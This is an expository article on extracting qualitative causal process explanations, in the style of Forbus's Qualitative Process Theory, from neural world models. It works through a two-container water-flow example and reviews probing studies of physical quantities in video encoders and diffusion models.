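# Extracting causal process explanations from neural models of physical systems

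## Process explanations of physical change and the networks that predict it

Extracting a causal process explanation from a neural network means taking a network that has learned to predict how a physical system changes and recovering from it an account of why the system changes: which properties matter, which mechanisms act on them, and when a mechanism starts or stops. The subject joins two lines of research that emerged decades apart. Since the late 1970s, researchers in qualitative reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence, have developed symbolic descriptions of continuous change. Researchers in the other line train neural networks on video, measurements and simulations until the networks predict well. Each trained network is a very large collection of unlabeled numbers.

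A pipe with a closed valve joins two identical, straight-sided open containers, A and B, standing on the same table. The water is 80 centimetres deep in A and 20 in B. Someone opens the valve. A network trained on many recordings of such containers takes the two levels and predicts the levels a few seconds later, say 74 and 26. Given those, it predicts 69.2 and 30.8, and so on until both levels settle near 50. This output doesn't explain why the levels change. A process explanation would be that water flows from A to B because the pressure in A is higher, and that the flow stops when the pressures are equal. This explanation contains no figures, so it can't be used to calculate the levels after ten seconds, but it applies to containers of any shape and to the case where B starts fuller and the water flows the other way.

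*Qualitative Process Theory* (Forbus, 1984) provides a vocabulary for explanations of this kind in everyday physical reasoning. Its first extended example is two partly filled containers and a pipe. In a 1993 retrospective, also titled *Qualitative process theory*, Forbus traced the theory to failures in his work on STEAMER, a tutoring system for people learning to run steam propulsion plants. He spent two weeks successfully explaining a pressure-reducing valve with the qualitative physics of the time, which represented each quantity only by whether a disturbance had pushed it up or down. He then spent two months on the rest of the plant and mostly failed. Quantities often had to be compared with several others at once, some of the causal arguments the program generated were absurd, and engineers explained steam plants by flows and phase changes, which crossed the boundaries between components.

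### Quantities without numbers

A quantity, in the theory, is a continuous property of an object: a level, a pressure, a temperature, an amount of water. It has an amount and a derivative (its rate of change), each with a sign and a magnitude. The basic theory treats numerical values as unknown and describes a quantity's value by its place in an ordering, which Forbus calls its quantity space. For example, the level of the water in B is above the bottom of B, below the rim of B and below the level in A. The ordering may be partial. If the level in A has not been compared with the rim of B, those two stay unordered, but much reasoning is still possible.

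Forbus uses an ordering rather than a set of labels such as "tall" and "very tall" because he holds that a qualitative description should draw only the distinctions that affect behaviour. Suppose the temperature of a pan of water is between 70 and 80 degrees Fahrenheit. Raising the upper limit to 85 doesn't change the description, since the water is still just warming. Raising it to 220 does, because the water could now be boiling. The description therefore needs to compare the temperature with the boiling point, which neither a label nor an arbitrary interval does.

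Values like these, at which a process starts or stops, are called limit points. As Forbus pointed out in *Qualitative Reasoning* (1996), a limit point can change. For example, the boiling point of a liquid rises with the pressure on it. In the containers, the limit point for the pressure in B is the pressure in A, which falls as A drains.

The water in B is an object only while B contains water. Forbus handles this with an individual view, his term for a description that holds under stated conditions. When a container can hold a liquid and the amount of that liquid in it is above zero, a piece of liquid exists with its own level and pressure. If A runs dry, its piece of liquid ceases to exist, and any process that depended on it ends.

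### The flow process in full

Quantities change in two ways, and the whole causal content of the theory rests on keeping them apart.

A direct influence is the effect of an active process on the rate of change of a quantity. It is written as I+ or I−. For example, I+(amount of water in B, flow rate) means that the flow rate adds to the derivative of the amount of water in B. When several direct influences act on the same quantity, its derivative is their sum.

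The second way is indirect. A qualitative proportionality is a statement that one quantity rises or falls with another, other things equal, without the formula. Forbus writes $Q_1 \propto_{Q+} Q_2$ when there is some function

$$Q_1 = f(\ldots, Q_2, \ldots)$$

that determines $Q_1$ and is strictly increasing in $Q_2$; with a minus sign the function is strictly decreasing. This is very little to know. The level of water in a cup is qualitatively proportional to the amount of water in it, and Forbus lists formulas that would all satisfy the statement: the level equals the amount, or its square, or the amount multiplied by the temperature. In a straight-sided container the true formula is the volume divided by the area of the base, and in a wine glass it is something uglier. One proportionality covers both. The dots in the formula matter as well, since they leave room for other quantities on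 which the level may also depend.

In each container, the water level rises with the amount of water, and the pressure at the bottom of an open container rises with the level. Forbus gives the second proportionality a named function that all such containers share if their bottoms are at the same height. Because they share this function, a higher level in A implies a higher pressure in A. If the containers had unrelated increasing functions, comparing their levels would not show which pressure was greater.

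A process is a mechanism that acts while its conditions hold and is the source of change. Its description has five parts. The table gives Forbus's full description of fluid flow between any source and destination, and shows how it applies to the two containers.

| Part | Fluid flow from *src* to *dst* | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | *src*, a contained liquid; *dst*, a contained liquid; *path*, a fluid path that connects them | The water in A; the water in B; the pipe |
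| Preconditions | *path* is aligned: it has no valves, or every valve is open | The valve is open |
| Quantity conditions | pressure(*src*) > pressure(*dst*) | The pressure in A is above the pressure in B |
| Relations | There is a quantity flow-rate; flow-rate $\propto_{Q+}$ (pressure(*src*) − pressure(*dst*)) | The greater the difference in pressure, the faster the flow |
| Influences | I−(amount-of(*src*), flow-rate); I+(amount-of(*dst*), flow-rate) | A loses water, and B gains it, at the flow rate |

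The process is active exactly while the preconditions and the quantity conditions both hold. Forbus separates the two sorts of condition because physics predicts only one of them. From the rates of change one can work out that the pressures will become equal. No theory of fluids predicts that a person will walk past and close the valve, yet the effects of closing it still have to come out right. (One line is missing from the process as he printed it. His process of heat flow includes a statement that the flow rate is above zero, and the fluid version leaves the reader to supply it. Without it the sign of the change in B would not strictly follow.)

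This description conserves water because the same flow rate appears in both influences, but the theory doesn't require conservation. Forbus says explicitly that he is offering a form for physical theories, not a particular physics. The same notation can describe a heat flow that carries "caloric fluid" from body to body, and Forbus uses it to write out Aristotle's account of motion, in which an object moves only while something pushes it. An explanation can therefore have all five parts and still be false, so finding that an explanation extracted from a network is well formed is no evidence that it is true.

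Under the sole mechanism assumption, which ties the vocabulary together, processes directly or indirectly cause every change in a physical system. In 1993 Forbus added an exception, already implied by the five parts, for the actions of agents. Only a process can impose a direct influence. A model is inconsistent if it allows a quantity to be influenced directly and indirectly at the same time. The proportionalities also may not form a loop. This rule still permits feedback like that in the containers, where the amount in A affects its level, the level affects the pressure, the pressure affects the flow rate, and the flow rate affects the amount. The last link is a direct influence on a rate of change, which takes time to act, so the proportionalities alone do not form a loop.

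### Why did the level in B rise?

The trace runs backwards from the observation.

1. No process influences a level directly. Level is qualitatively proportional to amount, so the level in B rose because the amount of water in B rose.
2. An amount of water changes only through a direct influence. If fluid flow is the only process in the vocabulary that has one (leave evaporation aside), some flow must have been acting.
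3. The individuals allow two instances of the process, a flow from A to B and a flow from B to A.
4. The valve was open, which satisfies the precondition of both. The pressure in A was higher than in B, which satisfies the quantity condition of the first and rules out the second. The flow from A to B was active.
5. That flow has a positive influence on the amount in B, and nothing opposed it. The amount rose.
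6. The pressure in A was higher because the level in A was higher. The level was higher because A began with more water, and there the trace ends, or passes to whoever filled the containers.

The same material can be used to predict what happens next, through a step Forbus calls limit analysis. The pressure in A is falling and the pressure in B is rising, so the two may meet. In principle A could run dry first, but the shape and position of the containers rule that out here. When the pressures meet, the quantity condition fails and the flow stops. Nothing then influences either amount, so by the sole mechanism assumption the levels stay where they are. This differs slightly from the arithmetic of the opening example, in which the gap between the levels shrinks by a fifth at each step (60, 48, 38.4 centimetres) and never quite closes. Forbus assumes that a quantity moving towards a limit point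 reaches it in finite time. He notes that dropping this assumption adds only one possible outcome, in which the present processes go on for ever.

A finite list of processes also lets a reasoner work by elimination. *A Note Concerning Qualitative Process Theory* (Forbus, 1982) gives the example of a large tank whose level is dropping although only two pipes lead into it. Only boiling, evaporation and flow can change the amount of fluid. There is no visible heat source and too little time for evaporation, so the cause must be flow. Measurement then shows that both pipes are carrying water in, which should make the level rise. One of the assumptions must therefore be wrong: there is another process, the water is evaporating or boiling after all, a measurement is faulty, or water is flowing through an unseen path. The most likely explanation is an unseen path, in this case a leak. As Forbus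 says, choosing the leak takes common sense from outside the theory, but the theory supplies the list of possible explanations. A network trained only on tanks without leaks would very likely predict a rise here, and its wrong prediction would not come with such a list. Elimination depends on the list of processes being complete, which would be hard to establish for processes recovered from a trained network.

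Because the theory specifies so little, its predictions can be ambiguous. Forbus's teaching slides, *Unit A1.3 Model construction and simulation*, give the example of three containers in a row, the first fuller than the second and the second fuller than the third. Water flows both into and out of the middle container, so whether its level rises or falls depends on which flow is faster, and the theory has no rates to compare unless someone supplies them. Two proportionalities with opposite effects are harder to resolve because, unlike direct influences, which add up, they depend on functions whose form is unknown. Following every possibility gives what the slides describe as a complete but unsound simulation. It predicts every physically possible behaviour, along with some impossible ones, such as paths for a block on a spring that violate conservation of energy. A network that outputs 74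 and 26 does not have this ambiguity, and for forecasting alone there would be no reason to replace it with a list of processes.

### Equations and causal graphs

A physicist might object that the containers already have a perfectly good explanation, a differential equation. If the flow is proportional to the difference in levels, then

$$S\,\frac{dh_B}{dt} = k\,(h_A - h_B),$$

where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the levels, $S$ is the area of the base and $k$ is larger for a wider pipe. This is far more precise than the process, and with its companion for A it yields the whole course of both levels. What it lacks is direction. The pressure at the bottom of a container is proportional to the level, and from that equation one can compute the pressure from the level or the level from the pressure equally well, though pouring in water is the only way that anyone would change either. Forbus's own example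 comes from the steam plant. Heat is the product of temperature and amount of stuff. A program that pushes a change through this equation can conclude that added heat raises the temperature, which is sensible. Holding the temperature fixed, it can as easily conclude that added heat changes the amount of stuff, which is not. Processes act on heat and on amounts and do not act directly on temperature, so in process theory only the first argument is available. Coiera (1992), in *The qualitative representation of physical systems*, put the general point bluntly: a function that has an inverse cannot be asymmetric, as causation is, so a causal reading has to come from outside the mathematics. (There are rival views, including one on which the direction can be computed from a whole set of equations.)

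The equation above also leaves out the conditions under which it holds. The valve must be open and there must be water at both ends of the pipe, facts that are normally given in the text around an equation. Forbus regards processes as the counterpart of differential equations, and the processes active at any moment do amount to a set of qualitative equations. When a process starts or stops, the set changes, and the process description includes the reason for the change.

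Forbus offers his account of causation only as a hypothesis about what people perceive as causal, namely the changes that processes make directly and the spread of those changes through dependencies. For example, a longer rectangle has more area than a shorter one of the same width, but people wouldn't call that causation. If someone stretches a rubber rectangle, though, people readily say that the extra length made the area grow, because there is now a mechanism. In *Qualitative representations*, Forbus (2018) later argued that symbolic descriptions of this type are central to human cognition. If he is right, process explanations suit human readers well, but it doesn't follow that anything inside a trained network has the same structure.

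Process theory can also be compared with causal graphs in the sense of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose formalism is now standard in much of causal inference. In such a graph each variable is a node, arrows run to it from the variables that directly determine it, and a function attached to each node gives its value. To intervene on a variable is to set it by hand and delete the arrows that lead into it. Part of the container example fits this form, since amount determines level, level determines pressure, and pressure determines flow rate. Flow rate also affects amount, but the usual graphs contain no cycles, so representing this effect requires a separate copy of the variables for each moment. The larger difference is that the arrows of a given graph are normally fixed, while in process theory they exist only as long as some process is active. One can add the valve to the graph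 as another variable, but the rule that a closed valve means no flow is then part of a function and is not visible in the graph. The arrows also do not name mechanisms, a complaint Coiera made about an older and cruder family of causal networks. His example is CASNET, a program for diagnosing glaucoma, in which a link with a strength of 0.9 ran from raised pressure at the optic nerve to reduced blood supply, but nothing represented vessels as tubes that pressure can squeeze. Pearl's graphs do come with a worked-out treatment of probability and exact rules for when data can determine the effect of an intervention, which Forbus's theory never had.

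### Networks that learn to predict

A world model is a learned system that predicts how the state of an environment will change. The survey *World Models* (2026) credits the current popularity of the idea to David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2018 trained an agent to compress what it observed and to use the compressed representation for control. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common design as two steps, encoding and then prediction. With $E$ for the encoder and $P$ for the predictor, they are

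$$z_t = E(o_t) \quad\text{and then}\quad z_{t+1} \sim P(z_t, a_t).$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, for instance one frame of a film of the containers. The encoder turns it into a list of numbers $z_t$. The predictor takes that list and an action $a_t$, such as a turn of the valve, and predicts the next list. The sign $\sim$ means that the prediction may be a probability distribution over possible lists. Training adjusts both the encoder and the predictor.

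The list $z_t$ is the latent state, the internal numbers a network uses to represent the system it is predicting. "Latent" means that nobody observes these numbers directly or decides in advance what each will stand for. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) requires that a latent state summarise aspects of the world beyond the current observation, change over time in a way that predicts what comes next, and reflect the effects of actions. One photograph of A and B, with the valve out of frame, does not show whether water is moving. To predict the next frame, the network's latent state must hold information from earlier ones, so many designs include a running memory. The textbook describes one family, used in PlaNet and Dreamer, that pairs a deterministic memory with a random part that represents uncertainty about the state.

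The state can also be explicit rather than latent. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial for roboticists, also lists models whose state consists of tracked points, symbolic statements or physical variables, and when the state is explicit, a symbolic program or a physics simulator can replace the network that predicts the next state. Four kinds of learned model matter most for extraction, and the two containers look rather different in each.

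A video encoder cuts a clip into small blocks, each covering a patch of the image over a few frames. It converts each block into a vector (a list of numbers) and revises the vectors through many layers. A common way to train an encoder is to hide part of the clip and have the network predict the hidden part, either as pixels or as the vectors that an encoder would produce for it. The encoder alone only represents a clip, but adding a predictor that carries the representation forward in time makes a world model. The latent state is then thousands of numbers from a chosen layer, and the water level in B, if it is represented, may be spread over many of them.

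Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, predict the next item of a sequence. A trajectory is a sequence of measurements, such as the pairs of levels 80 and 20, 74 and 26, and 69.2 and 30.8 for the containers. A transformer trained on trajectories receives only the measurements. Its latent state is the set of vectors that it holds for each time step at each layer. Finding the levels there is unsurprising because they are already in the input. The interesting question is what else the network computes to predict the next pair, and whether any of it corresponds to a difference in pressure or a flow rate.

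In a graph network, the modeller decides beforehand what the objects are and which of them interact. Each container would be a node and the pipe an edge between them. At every step, a small network computes a vector, called a message, for each edge from the states of the two nodes it joins. A second small network then updates each node from the sum of its incoming messages. This resembles Forbus's scheme, in which the individuals are given and influences add, so the message is an obvious place to look for the flow. But ordinary training does not require the message to be the flow rate in litres per second, or even a single number.

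Learned fluid simulators work at the finest level of detail. Engineers train them on the output of conventional numerical solvers, usually to get similar results faster. The input is the velocity and often the pressure at every point of a grid, or the positions and velocities of many particles, and the output is the same quantities a moment later. Pressure may therefore be labelled from the start, but events at the scale of a pipe, such as "water is flowing from A to B", are not. Such an event corresponds to a pattern over thousands of velocities, and someone has to decide that the pattern counts as one event.

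### What a trained network does not contain

A trained network must depend on some regularity in its data, but that regularity may not take a form from which anyone could read a cause. Some researchers nevertheless assume that a model that learns to predict also learns causes. *WoW* (2025), which presents a world model for robots, defines the training objective as reducing prediction error and claims that this objective compels the model to internalise physical laws and causal relationships. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) makes much the same claim for any model of how the state changes under actions. The example of the two containers shows why prediction does not guarantee an explanation.

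*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) sets two conditions for a good world model. The latent state must retain all the information about the true state that the observations provide. And predicting forward from an encoded state must agree with encoding the state that really follows. In symbols, with $\mathbf h$ for the encoder, $\hat{\mathbf f}$ for the learned dynamics and $x_t$ for the observation,

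$$\hat{\mathbf f}(\mathbf h(x_t), a_t) = \mathbf h(x_{t+1}).$$

If the valve stays open, the action drops out, and a network could encode the containers in two numbers, $u = h_A + h_B$ and $v = h_A - h_B$. In the running example, $u$ stays at 100 because no water is lost, while $v$ starts at 60 and the network multiplies it by 0.8 at each step. This network meets both conditions exactly, and its predictions are perfect because each level can be computed back from $u$ and $v$. Yet neither number is the level in A or the level in B, nothing in the network is a pressure, and the movement of water from one place to another is represented only by a constant and a shrinking number. Any other reversible encoding of the two levels would work as well, including far less readable ones, and a real network has thousands of numbers rather than two.

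So a network lacks labelled quantities. It also lacks a list of processes, because it applies the same arithmetic at every step, whether the water is flowing, boiling or standing still, and may have no component that handles only flow. Finally, it lacks stated conditions. If the valve is open in every training film, nothing in training makes the network's numbers depend on whether it is open, so the network never learns that precondition, and it cannot be recovered.

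Only some of the quantity conditions that separate processes correspond to an abrupt change in the function a network computes. Forbus's account has two possible flows, one in each direction, and each switches on or off when the pressures cross. The network above multiplies by 0.8 for flow in either direction and for no flow, so nothing in it switches. "The flow stops when the pressures are equal" correctly describes the point where $v$ is zero, but the division into processes at that point comes from the person describing the network. By contrast, the temperature of water heated in an open pan rises and then stops rising when the water boils, and an accurate predictor has to reproduce that change somehow.

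An extracted explanation can be true of the network without being true of the physical system. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose that a network uses a given model of the world if its computation can be split into two steps, one from the input to the state of that model and one from that state to the output. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner's network converts a camera image into a position on a floor plan, then uses that position to set the motors. They add conditions to exclude cases where the split follows trivially from the data or the task. Someone could show that the network computes its output this way without checking whether the floor plan is accurate.

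An explanation is *faithful* if it is true of how the network computes its predictions, and *correct* if it is true of the physical system. Suppose a network predicts the water levels in the containers by finding the most similar recording in its training data and copying what came next. The explanation "Water flows from A to B because the pressure in A is higher" is then correct but unfaithful. "The levels will be 74 and 26 because they were in the nearest recording" is faithful but false as an account of the water. A network can predict familiar containers well whether it copies recordings or uses pressure, so finding out which it does requires tests of the network itself.

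## Finding physical quantities inside a network

An explanation in Forbus's form starts from quantities, so the first step in extracting such an explanation from a trained network is to find those quantities in the network. The usual method is to train a probe, a small model that estimates a chosen quantity from the latent state, without changing the network.

### How a probe works

Take a video encoder and a few hundred films of the two containers, with one measurement of the level in B for each film.

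1. Run every film through the encoder and record the activations, meaning the numbers that one chosen layer computes. Averaged over all the patches of film $i$, they form a vector $h_i$ of perhaps a thousand numbers.
2. On most of the films, fit a linear map from the activations to the measured level $y_i$:

$$\hat y_i = w \cdot h_i + b.$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ minimise $\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$. The second term keeps the weights small. Without it, a thousand weights could fit a few hundred films perfectly by accident.

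3. Apply the map to the films left out of the fitting, and compute

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average level. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that does no better than guessing the average every time scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

4. Repeat for each layer, to see at what depth the level becomes readable.

For a yes-or-no property, the score is the percentage of correct answers. Step 3 must use whole films because frames from one film look nearly alike, so a probe trained on some of them can do well on the rest by recognising the film.

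A probe's score is hard to interpret without a comparison. One control is to shuffle the measured levels among the films and fit the probe again. When Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) shuffled their targets this way in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, the average $R^2$ was −0.056, close to zero, as expected. Another control is to probe an untrained copy of the network with random weights, which still passes on much of its input in scrambled form. If the probe does as well on this copy, the score is not a result of training. Researchers can also probe the input itself.

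A high score on held-out films shows that a weighted sum of the activations recovers the quantity for similar films, but not that the network uses the quantity in its computation. For example, the network described earlier encodes the levels in the two containers as $u = h_A + h_B$ and $v = h_A - h_B$. The level in B is $(u - v)/2$, the pressure there is proportional to that level, and the flow rate is proportional to $v$. All three are linear in $u$ and $v$, so a probe for each would score exactly 1, even though the network encodes only the sum and difference of the levels.

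The probe may also be using information that is only correlated with the quantity. On the clips that *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) used, a probe on SigLIP, an encoder trained on still images and captions, identified the direction of motion 97.4% of the time, compared with 98.8% for a probe on the video encoder V-JEPA. The object's position at the first time step was enough to predict the direction.

The results also depend on the choice of probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli et al., 2026) tested several encoders on pairs of similar videos, one physically plausible and one not, and counted a pair only if the probe classified both correctly (independent guessing would give 25%). On the same kind of V-JEPA activations, a linear probe got 47.5% of the pairs, a small neural network 87.7%, and a probe with its own attention layers, which could compare different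 moments of the video, 95.0%. But a probe that can compare moments may be computing some of the physics itself, so many studies use only linear probes.

### Speed, direction and impossible events

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed probing study of video encoders so far. It covers VideoMAE-v2 and three sizes of V-JEPA 2. Both models learn by predicting hidden parts of a clip, V-JEPA 2 as vectors and VideoMAE-v2 as pixels.

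Their first task used IntPhys, a set of matched videos in which an object either behaves normally or impossibly vanishes, changes shape or breaks off its path. The two versions differ only at a single breakpoint frame. In every size of V-JEPA 2, linear probe accuracy stayed near chance (50%) for roughly the first third of the layers, then climbed steeply to between 85 and 95%. It peaked in the middle third and declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar rise, but the smaller ones did not show it reliably. Joseph and colleagues call the depth of this rise the Physics Emergence Zone. The same jump appeared when the probe had to detect shuffled frames, but not when it had to count objects, classify still images or recognise everyday actions, so the jump seems specific to tasks that depend on the order of events.

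To find out which quantities the network represents, they simulated 392 clips of a ball rolling in a straight line, seen from above. Each clip lasted two thirds of a second, and there were seven random starting positions for each combination of eight directions and seven speeds. Randomizing the positions removes the shortcut in the *V-JEPA-LM* clips. A further 280 clips showed a ball accelerating steadily from rest. Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but they could read direction reliably only from one third of the way through the network. At that depth, the encoding of direction also stopped depending on where the ball was in the frame, so a probe trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other. Direction also emerged late in CLEVRER, a set of videos with several moving objects, though the scores for individual objects were all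 below 0.4.

The readings of speed from the early layers are the hardest to interpret, because Joseph and colleagues report no control with an untrained network or shuffled labels. Each patch in V-JEPA 2 covers two consecutive frames, so even the first layer receives some information about how far the ball moved, and an untrained network might preserve that information just as well. The missing controls matter less for impossible events, because the first third of the same network scores at chance and so serves as a partial control.

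Their conclusion about acceleration is even weaker. They argue that the encoder doesn't derive acceleration from velocity, because both become readable at the same stage. But every accelerating ball started at rest, so its average speed over the clip was exactly proportional to its acceleration, and a probe that picked up only average speed would have seemed to find acceleration.

#### One variable or many?

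A classical physics simulator stores a ball's velocity once and reuses it wherever it is needed. Joseph and colleagues concluded that the encoders do not work in a similar way.

Part of their case is geometrical. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, which has 1,024 dimensions in the large V-JEPA 2, and a series of probes for one property spans a subspace. They reasoned that if the encoder used the ball's direction of motion to judge plausibility, the subspaces for the two should overlap. Over most layers, the average angles between the motion subspaces and the subspace for impossible events ranged from 69° to 83°, with the lower angles for direction and the higher ones for speed. An angle of 90° would mean no overlap. They point out that random subspaces of the same sizes would overlap about as much, so the encoder's two abilities share no more of the space than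 expected by chance.

Near-orthogonal subspaces don't rule out reuse, though. A program could compute the ball's direction at every moment, compare successive values and set a separately stored flag when the ball turns back for no reason. A linear probe for impossible events would pick up the flag but not the direction, because no direction of travel is impossible in itself. We would therefore expect near-orthogonal subspaces from this program too, even though it uses direction to set the flag.

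Joseph and colleagues also measured how many features carry information about direction. They trained a probe for direction, removed the features it used from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes failed. They had to remove 40 to 50 features one third of the way through the network and up to 80 near the output, compared with about 20 for plausibility. They interpret this as a sign that direction is spread over dozens of dimensions. They also found units tuned to every compass direction, arranged in a ring, much as in the visual cortex of primates.

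The number depends heavily on the procedure. A linear probe can beat guessing only if the activations covary with its target. Here the targets are the sine and cosine of the angle, and their covariances with the activations form just two vectors. Removing those two directions from the activations would prevent any linear probe from beating guessing. Removing the probes' weights takes many more rounds because good weights also have to cancel whatever else the activations contain, so they point in different directions from the covariance vectors. The count therefore shows that removing one probe's weights leaves some readable information about the angle, but not that the encoder needs forty-odd variables to represent it.

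#### Suppressing attention and steering direction

A transformer uses attention to move information between patches. Joseph and colleagues blocked attention to nearby patches only in the Physics Emergence Zone, then probed the network again. As a check, they measured how well the network could classify still photographs from ImageNet.

| Attention blocked | Direction ($R^2$) | Possible or impossible (%) | ImageNet (%) |
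|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Within 7 patches in space | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Within 3 time slices | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time slice | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

Blocking attention nearby in both space and time almost wiped out direction and left ImageNet accuracy practically unchanged. The damage was therefore specific to motion. The rows also come apart in an informative way. With direction down to 0.14, the probe still caught some impossible events; with direction at 0.83, blocking three time slices had reduced it to chance. This is better evidence than the angles that judging plausibility takes more, or other, information than a readable direction. ("Nearby" is generous for the three slices. The model divides a clip into eight, so a patch in the middle is left with one slice to attend to.)

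In the steering experiment, Joseph and colleagues used clips of balls rolling in eight directions to train up to 25 successive probes, then altered the activations at layer 8 so that all the probes used would report 90°. Altering the activations along a single probe had almost no effect. With all the probes, the error was under half a degree, according to the main text. In a stricter version, a separate probe trained on other clips read the altered activations. Its average distance from the target fell from 82.9° to 11.9° when 20 probes were used for steering. Both versions measured the direction a probe decoded from the altered activations and did not test the model's predictions, so the experiment does not show whether V-JEPA 2 would then predict a ball rolling in a different direction.

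### Why process explanations need shared variables

In the flow process, the pressure in A appears in both the quantity condition and the relation that sets the flow rate. If someone put a flame under B, boiling and flow would both influence the amount of water in B, and their effects could be added only because they act on the same quantity. A process theory therefore depends on variables that are compact, so that an influence has one thing to change, and reusable, so that several processes can refer to them. Joseph and colleagues say they did not find these properties.

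If they are right, we could still write a process explanation in terms of the probes' outputs. A probe turns a thousand numbers into one, which can rise, fall and reach a limit point. The explanation could even be correct, but it wouldn't be faithful, because that single number would exist in the probe and not in the network.

It is too early to conclude this for physics in general. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only encoders trained by masking and that their tasks don't isolate contact, forces or long interactions, which leaves out most of what processes explain. In the 392 clips of steady rolling, for example, no motion starts or stops. Other researchers have looked for a force inside networks trained on orbits. Joseph and colleagues also mention a transformer trained on simulated differential equations, in which a change along a few dimensions was enough to steer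 the physics. They suspect that the training data and the objective determine whether a network ends up with compact variables.

### Probing video diffusion models

A video diffusion model generates a clip by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. To save computation, it works on a compressed version of the video produced by a separate network, a variational autoencoder (VAE). Joseph and colleagues left these models out because the computation is spread over so many steps. Clips from video diffusion models often break the laws of physics, so it would be interesting if the models' activations represented physics more accurately than the clips do.

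Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, claim that they do. Probing requires videos whose physics is known, but a diffusion model normally generates its own, so they ran the generation process backwards from real videos to noise and recorded the activations. Linear probes then separated plausible from impossible videos in three models. For the smallest, WAN-1.3B, accuracy averaged 81.27% across layers and two benchmarks, compared with 71.36% for the large V-JEPA 2. (Averaging over layers lowers V-JEPA 2's score if the first third of its layers are near chance, as Joseph and colleagues found.) In simulated clips of a thrown ball, probes recovered the starting position almost perfectly and the starting velocity with an $R^2$ between 0.88 and nearly 1. The plausibility probe scored only 50% on the model's compressed video input, so Esmati and colleagues concluded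 that the diffusion model constructs the signal itself.

*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) argues that the last step doesn't hold. Everything the network computes about a real video comes from the compressed video, the text prompt and noise. Processing can't add information, so no layer can contain more information about plausibility than these inputs do. But a layer can put that information into a form that a simple probe can use.

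Ghorbani went back to WAN's compressed videos and confirmed that linear probes stayed near chance, even when they kept track of time. Then he divided the picture into a four-by-four grid and gave the probe the absolute change between frames in each cell. With that one fixed step, the probe picked the possible video of a pair 77.9% of the time, and 79.6% when it also had the original grid values. In a thousand runs with shuffled labels, the average was 49.9%. The signal was therefore already in the input, but averaging over the whole clip hides the large local change that a vanishing object leaves. Ghorbani grants that the diffusion model may still make the signal much easier to read, since his best score on single videos was 62.1%.

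The same caution applies to gravity. Kneifl and colleagues simulated rolling, colliding and thrown objects, with 200 videos of each, then added noise to the videos and probed three large diffusion models for exact physical quantities. At a single moment of the clip, probes predicted the strength of gravity with an $R^2$ of only 0.07 to 0.12 from the compressed video, compared with 0.41 to 0.81 from the activations. They take this to mean that the models work gravity out rather than inherit it from the input. But gravity is an acceleration, and recovering it from positions takes a calculation that a linear probe on the compressed video can't perform, so the low scores don't show that the input lacked the information. The higher scores do show that the models have done a good part of this calculation, which is useful for extraction in any case.

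Kneifl and colleagues also found that the one or two percent of patches that lay on an object gave better readings than the whole frame, so the quantities seem to be attached to individual objects, as Forbus's scheme requires. Probes trained on one scene often kept working when the scene changed, such as when a soda can replaced a rolling ball or three more balls joined a collision. For each new scene, Kneifl and colleagues adjusted only the scale and offset of the readings, using ten videos. Over all such changes, the median $R^2$ was 0.876 for one model and 0.905 for another. For the third, Open-Sora, it was only 0.295, down from 0.842 within the original scenes, so a good score on familiar scenes evidently doesn't guarantee that a probe has found something general. Kneifl and colleagues also say that their probes read physical states but don't test whether the laws connecting those states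 hold, and their scenes contain no fluids.

Ghorbani mainly tested models that generate human movement from text, where the physics of a motion follows exactly from the positions of the joints. At every step, these models produce a rough estimate of the finished motion. When Ghorbani tuned probes on the estimate and on the layers with equal care, adding a layer to the estimate did not improve predictions of the final motion's balance. Pooled over several runs, the estimate reached an $R^2$ of 0.889 and the layer 0.863. Before this tuning, the layer had scored higher. A fifth of the way through generation, a linear probe on the best layer reached 0.838, compared with 0.783 for the balance computed from the estimate. The one exception was the rate at which a jumping body falls, where adding a layer raised the $R^2$ from 0.35 to 0.43, though this gain faded as generation went on.

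He also found that the label on the "gravity" probe, which had scored 0.82, was misleading. In about three quarters of the frames with a gravity value, the body was hovering above the ground without falling, so the probe was mostly distinguishing hovering from falling. How fast a body falls is much harder to read, with scores of 0.35 and 0.43.

Studies also disagree about whether diffusion models or encoders hold more physical information. With the attention-based probe, Punzo and colleagues found that the diffusion model LTX-Video trailed every encoder they tried on two benchmarks, whereas Esmati and colleagues had placed it above the encoders. The videos partly overlapped, since more than half of the pairs in one of Punzo's benchmarks came from InfLevel, which Esmati and colleagues had also used. The choice of probe probably explains much of the conflict, because a stronger probe can find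 information that a linear one misses, and this can change how the models rank. When Punzo and colleagues used linear probes, as Esmati and colleagues had, LTX-Video was slightly ahead on one benchmark (50.2% against 47.9% for the best encoder) and about level with the leaders on the other.

The most important layers also differ from the most readable one. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer of WAN at a time while it generated a video, and used their probes to judge how much less plausible the video became. Noise reduced plausibility most in the first nine of the thirty layers, especially around layers 3 to 5, whereas plausibility was easiest to read at layer 22.

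### Variables that nobody has named

Every probe tests for a quantity that the researcher chose in advance. If a network represents the containers by $u$ and $v$, a researcher who probes for the levels will find them and may never learn about $u$ and $v$. Some methods therefore have the network learn its own small set of variables, which researchers name afterwards.

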